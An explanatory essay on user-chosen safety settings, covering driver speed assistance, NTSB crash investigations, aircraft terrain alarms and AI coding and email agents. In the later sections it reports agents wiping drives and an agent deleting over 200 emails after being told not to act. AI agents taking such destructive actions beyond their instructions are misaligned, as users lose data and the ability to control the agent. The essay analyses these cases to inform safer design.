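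A lax threshold can still be the better choice if it gets faster drivers to use the system. Suppose that 60 of every 100 drivers usually go 5 mph over the limit and the other 40 go 15 mph over. If a system holds cars to 2 mph over, 30 drivers would choose it, all from the slower group, and it would slow each by 3 mph. If it holds cars to 10 mph over, 40 of the slower drivers and 20 of the faster ones would choose it. It would not affect the slower drivers, but it would slow the faster ones by 5 mph each. The lax system would slow fewer people, but they are the ones who drive most dangerously.

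Letting drivers choose between the two thresholds could combine these benefits, slowing 30 drivers by 3 mph and 20 by 5 mph. This is a good argument for an adjustable setting with no option laxer than 10 mph over the limit. The argument fails if drivers who would have accepted the strict threshold pick the lax one once it is available. The threshold could also vary by place, since Reagan and Cicchino found high acceptance for speed assistance in school zones.

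People who say they would keep a system on may not do so. Few of the cars checked at US dealerships had their audible speed warning on, although this was partly because of the factory settings. Reagan and Cicchino suggest that acceptance could rise as more cars have the technology and drivers gain experience with it.

### People who choose more protection

Several of the developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed had tightened their agents' permissions without being told to. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. Another preferred to review each change separately because he wanted full control over the code. They did this as much for the quality of their work as for safety, so they might loosen the settings again if their agents made fewer mistakes.

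Many of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed were similarly cautious. About 22 per cent refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer every request, and 56 per cent said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. About half said they set limits before the agent started work. This seems inconsistent with the small number of blocking rules UpGuard found in published settings files, but people can also set limits elsewhere, for example in a sandbox or in written instructions to the agent.

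People who bypass an official protection sometimes replace it with one of their own. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, found that 108 of 118 employees interviewed at a multinational company said they took active steps to protect the information they handled. One, for example, made a manager lock an unattended screen. "Shadow security" is the researchers' term for the substitutes that employees create when they think they can't follow the official rules. The employees had volunteered after an invitation in a company newsletter, encouraged by the head of information security, so they may have been more conscientious than their colleagues.

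These substitutes can be weaker than people think. Some employees of the energy company wiped their unencrypted USB drives after use, not realising that others could recover the deleted files. But their effort suggests that they objected to how slow the encrypted drives were rather than to protection itself. A fast encrypted drive might have satisfied them and the company.

Some agent users would accept tighter limits in return for fewer interruptions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56 per cent wanted more detailed control over what an agent could do or access. One respondent wanted to confine the agent to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch it all the time.

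## Investigated accidents and incidents in which a user's setting mattered

After an accident, investigators can sometimes recover the setting a user chose and a second-by-second record of what followed, and use them to work out whether a stricter setting would have changed the outcome. They cannot tell how often lax settings cause harm, because nobody investigates the trips and sessions in which nothing went wrong.

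### Speeding through roadworks in Philadelphia

In March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) ran into a stopped car on a Philadelphia motorway and pushed it into another. The drivers of the two stopped cars died; one had broken down and the other had stopped to help. The Ford's driver, who had minor injuries, was using BlueCruise, a hands-free mode in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

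Roadworks had lowered the speed limit to 45 mph, but the driver had let the car cruise at 72 mph. According to the records, cruise control was active and she was not pressing the accelerator. Ford offers a cruise control that follows speed limits, and drivers can let it exceed them by up to 20 mph. NTSB inferred that she had this speed-limit feature off, because it would have held the car to 65 mph. That inference depends on the car's camera having detected the roadworks signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, and with that limit the feature would have allowed 75 mph.

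The table shows what other speeds would have meant, based on the 524 feet over which NTSB calculated that the stopped car was visible.

| Cruising speed | Setting that would have produced it | Time in view | Impact energy without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | Speed-limit control with no allowance | 7.9 seconds | 39% |
| 55 mph | The same, if the camera missed the signs | 6.5 seconds | 58% |
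| 65 mph | Speed-limit control with the largest allowance | 5.5 seconds | 81% |
| 72 mph | The driver's actual speed | 5.0 seconds | 100% |

Turning the control on at its laxest level would therefore have helped little. At 45 mph, an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, although a car ahead that swerved around the stopped vehicles would have hidden them for part of that time. But NTSB estimated that this driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit and thought she was probably using her phone. For her, a lower speed would mainly have weakened the impact and made the car's own warning and brakes more likely to help.

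Her speed also removed a protection, because above 65 mph Ford's cruise control deliberately does not slow for stationary vehicles. At longer distances, its sensors are more likely to mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, which is why Ford set the threshold. The owner's manual says the system is not designed to avoid crashes, but it does not mention this threshold. A driver who had read the manual would still not have known that, at 72 mph instead of 65, the system would not slow for a stopped car.

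The driver had left automatic braking on and the collision warning at its normal timing. A survey of those two settings would have counted her as well protected.

NTSB said that expecting drivers to understand such limitations while judging the risk of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy". It recommended that Ford require automatic braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is on in new cars, and choose speed allowances that suit the road and the system's abilities. The braking requirement would set a minimum level of protection only while the car is doing much of the driving. That requirement would not have changed this crash, because automatic braking was on but did not activate. NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for such systems. BlueCruise can be used at up to 113 mph when the driver's hands are on the wheel.

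Investigators cannot count how many crashes happen with the speed-limit control off, because Ford's cars do not record whether it is on. Eight days earlier, a driver in San Antonio had died in a crash with another Mach-E, which was travelling at 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. The car could have reached that speed with the control on or off. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later, when the Mach-E's driver wrote about it on an owners' forum.

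### A lax setting that made little difference

Accident records may include a lax setting that did little harm. In 2018, Tesla's Autopilot system was steering a Model X and controlling its speed in Mountain View, California. The NTSB found that the driver had set the cruising speed to 75 mph in a 65 mph zone and the following distance to 1, the shortest of seven settings, which kept the car about 0.9 seconds behind the one ahead.

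About six seconds before the crash, Autopilot began steering the car out of its lane and into the paved area between the motorway and an exit. The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The driver, who was most likely distracted by a game on his phone, died, and another motorist had minor injuries.

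If the driver had set the speed to the legal limit, the impact would have had about 16 per cent less energy. A longer following distance would not have kept the car in its lane. In a statement after the crash, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), Tesla stressed that the driver had the distance "set to minimum". But Tesla also said he had an unobstructed view of the barrier for about five seconds, so the short following distance had not hidden it from him.

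The NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations in Autopilot's software and found that the driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion. The agency had already asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and now classified Tesla's response as unacceptable. Such a restriction would limit where drivers could use Autopilot. In this crash, the choice of where to use it mattered more than the following distance.

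### Terrain warnings silenced in Alaska

In 2015, a sightseeing plane hit a mountainside near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing the pilot and eight cruise-ship passengers. The plane had a terrain warning system, which sounds an alarm when a plane is about to hit the ground, but the pilot had set it to "Inhibit". AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* reports that pilots in the area commonly did this because the alarm went off so often. According to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, pilots complained that it warned them continuously below 700 feet, while they often flew at 500 feet or lower.

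If the system had been on, the pilot would probably have heard a warning before the crash. But he might also have heard warnings for much of the flight, which would have made the last one easy to ignore. His own life depended on his choice, so frequent false alarms and a habit shared with colleagues explain it better than disregard for harm to others.

Forcing pilots to keep the alarm on would not have made it more informative. After the crash, NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to find ways to warn pilots effectively with fewer false alarms. In a presentation on another Alaskan crash, NTSB (2018) pointed out that inhibited alerts stay off until the pilot turns them back on, so pilots may fly unprotected for long periods without meaning to. It recommended changing the requirements so that the alerts would not stay off indefinitely, an approach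 similar to the automatic resets in cars.

In July 2018, another floatplane hit a mountain in the same region with its terrain warning inhibited. Anchorage Daily News (2018) quoted the president of the plane's operating company as saying that the FAA did not require the system to be on when pilots were navigating by sight.

### AI agents that deleted files

Two people who let coding agents run commands without approval lost files in much the same way, but one lost far more because he had no backups.

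In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user says he asked the agent to copy a software project to his computer. The agent wrote a command to delete an old folder first, in case that was needed. Because two Windows programs treat quotation marks differently, the command applied to much more than that folder. The user says it deleted hundreds of thousands of files, including his documents and code for his business. He and Cursor's staff both say he had Auto-Run on, in a mode that ran commands without asking him.

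The stricter setting, Ask Every Time, would have shown the user the command before running it. He might have refused it because he had not asked for anything to be deleted, or approved it as routine cleaning because the error was in how Windows would read the quotation marks. Cursor's staff accepted that approval would not eliminate the risk. They also said that commands on Windows did not yet run in a sandbox, which could have confined the deletion to the project.

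The other user, a photographer with little programming experience, was using Google's Antigravity to build a tool for sorting pictures. He had chosen Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without the user's input. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the agent tried to clear temporary project files but wiped his whole D: drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. Most of the files were already backed up on another drive.

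If both users had known the risk, Turbo mode might still have been a reasonable choice for the photographer because he had a backup, but Auto-Run would have been a poor choice for the other man, who had none. Neither product's setting depended on whether the user had a backup.

Approval prompts do not always prevent such losses. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes a Claude Code user who lost all his personal files even with permission checks on. The checks did not detect that the command would expand to cover far more than it appeared to. In a similar incident, the agent tried to delete a stray folder named "~", which is also the symbol for the user's entire home folder. Someone who did not know this could read the command carefully and still approve it.

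Another user reported in *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* that the agent had wiped his machine. Someone replied that this happened "quite rarely" but gave no figure. The man who lost his C: drive had used Cursor for over a year and said the model he used had never done anything like this.

### An instruction that was not a setting

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost emails even though she had asked for more protection. In February 2026, she told an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

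Yue had sensibly tried the agent on a test inbox first. Goldman (2026) reports that it worked there for weeks before Yue gave it access to her real inbox. She later called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Yue's instruction was text for the AI model to follow, and nothing prevented the deletions when the model failed to follow it. Relying on that instruction was a different mistake from choosing a lax setting. An enforced setting works outside the model. For example, Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action against the user's rules before passing it on. If Yue had used such a program with a rule against deleting, it would have blocked the agent's attempts to delete her emails.

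Even that protection depends on identifying which tools can delete things, which Yan's program does with an AI model. In a deliberately difficult test with 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's label for the main action matched human reviewers' labels 90 per cent of the time. If the model labelled a deletion tool as harmless with high confidence, the user's rule would not apply.

Without an enforced rule, Yue had about as much protection as someone with approvals off. Designers could prevent this confusion by telling users when their request to approve actions is only an instruction and offering to make it an enforced rule.

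### Who is responsible for a weak setting

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond to the stopped cars because of alcohol and distraction, with overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed two contributing factors, her speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise, which had permitted that speed.

According to WardsAuto, Ford responded that alcohol impairment, not BlueCruise, was a factor in the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes, and that NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures. This does not answer NTSB's criticism of the choices Ford designed the system to allow, which can be unsafe even when the system works as intended.

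Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. In March 2026, Newsday reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date. A verdict in the criminal case would not settle whether Ford should have let her cruise at that speed.

Cursor's staff argued, much as Ford had, that Auto-Run had worked as intended and that users should choose Ask Every Time for "destructive scenarios". The user had already objected that he never told the agent to delete anything, and another forum member asked how copying a project could endanger files outside it. Their objection is strong, because the advice helps only people who can tell in advance which tasks will lead the agent to delete files. But the user knew that commands would run without his approval, and he had chosen not to back up important files.

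The photographer thought responsibility was "shared" between the user who trusted the tool and the company that built it without safeguards against obviously dangerous commands. Google said it was investigating.

Responsibility can be divided by what the user and the maker could each have known when the user chose the setting. The Philadelphia driver could have known that she was drunk and speeding, but not that above 65 mph her cruise control did not respond to stopped cars. Ford knew about that limit and could have explained it or capped the speed. The Cursor user knew his files had no backup, and Cursor knew its Windows version had no sandbox. In both cases, the maker could have reduced the danger without knowing anything about the user.
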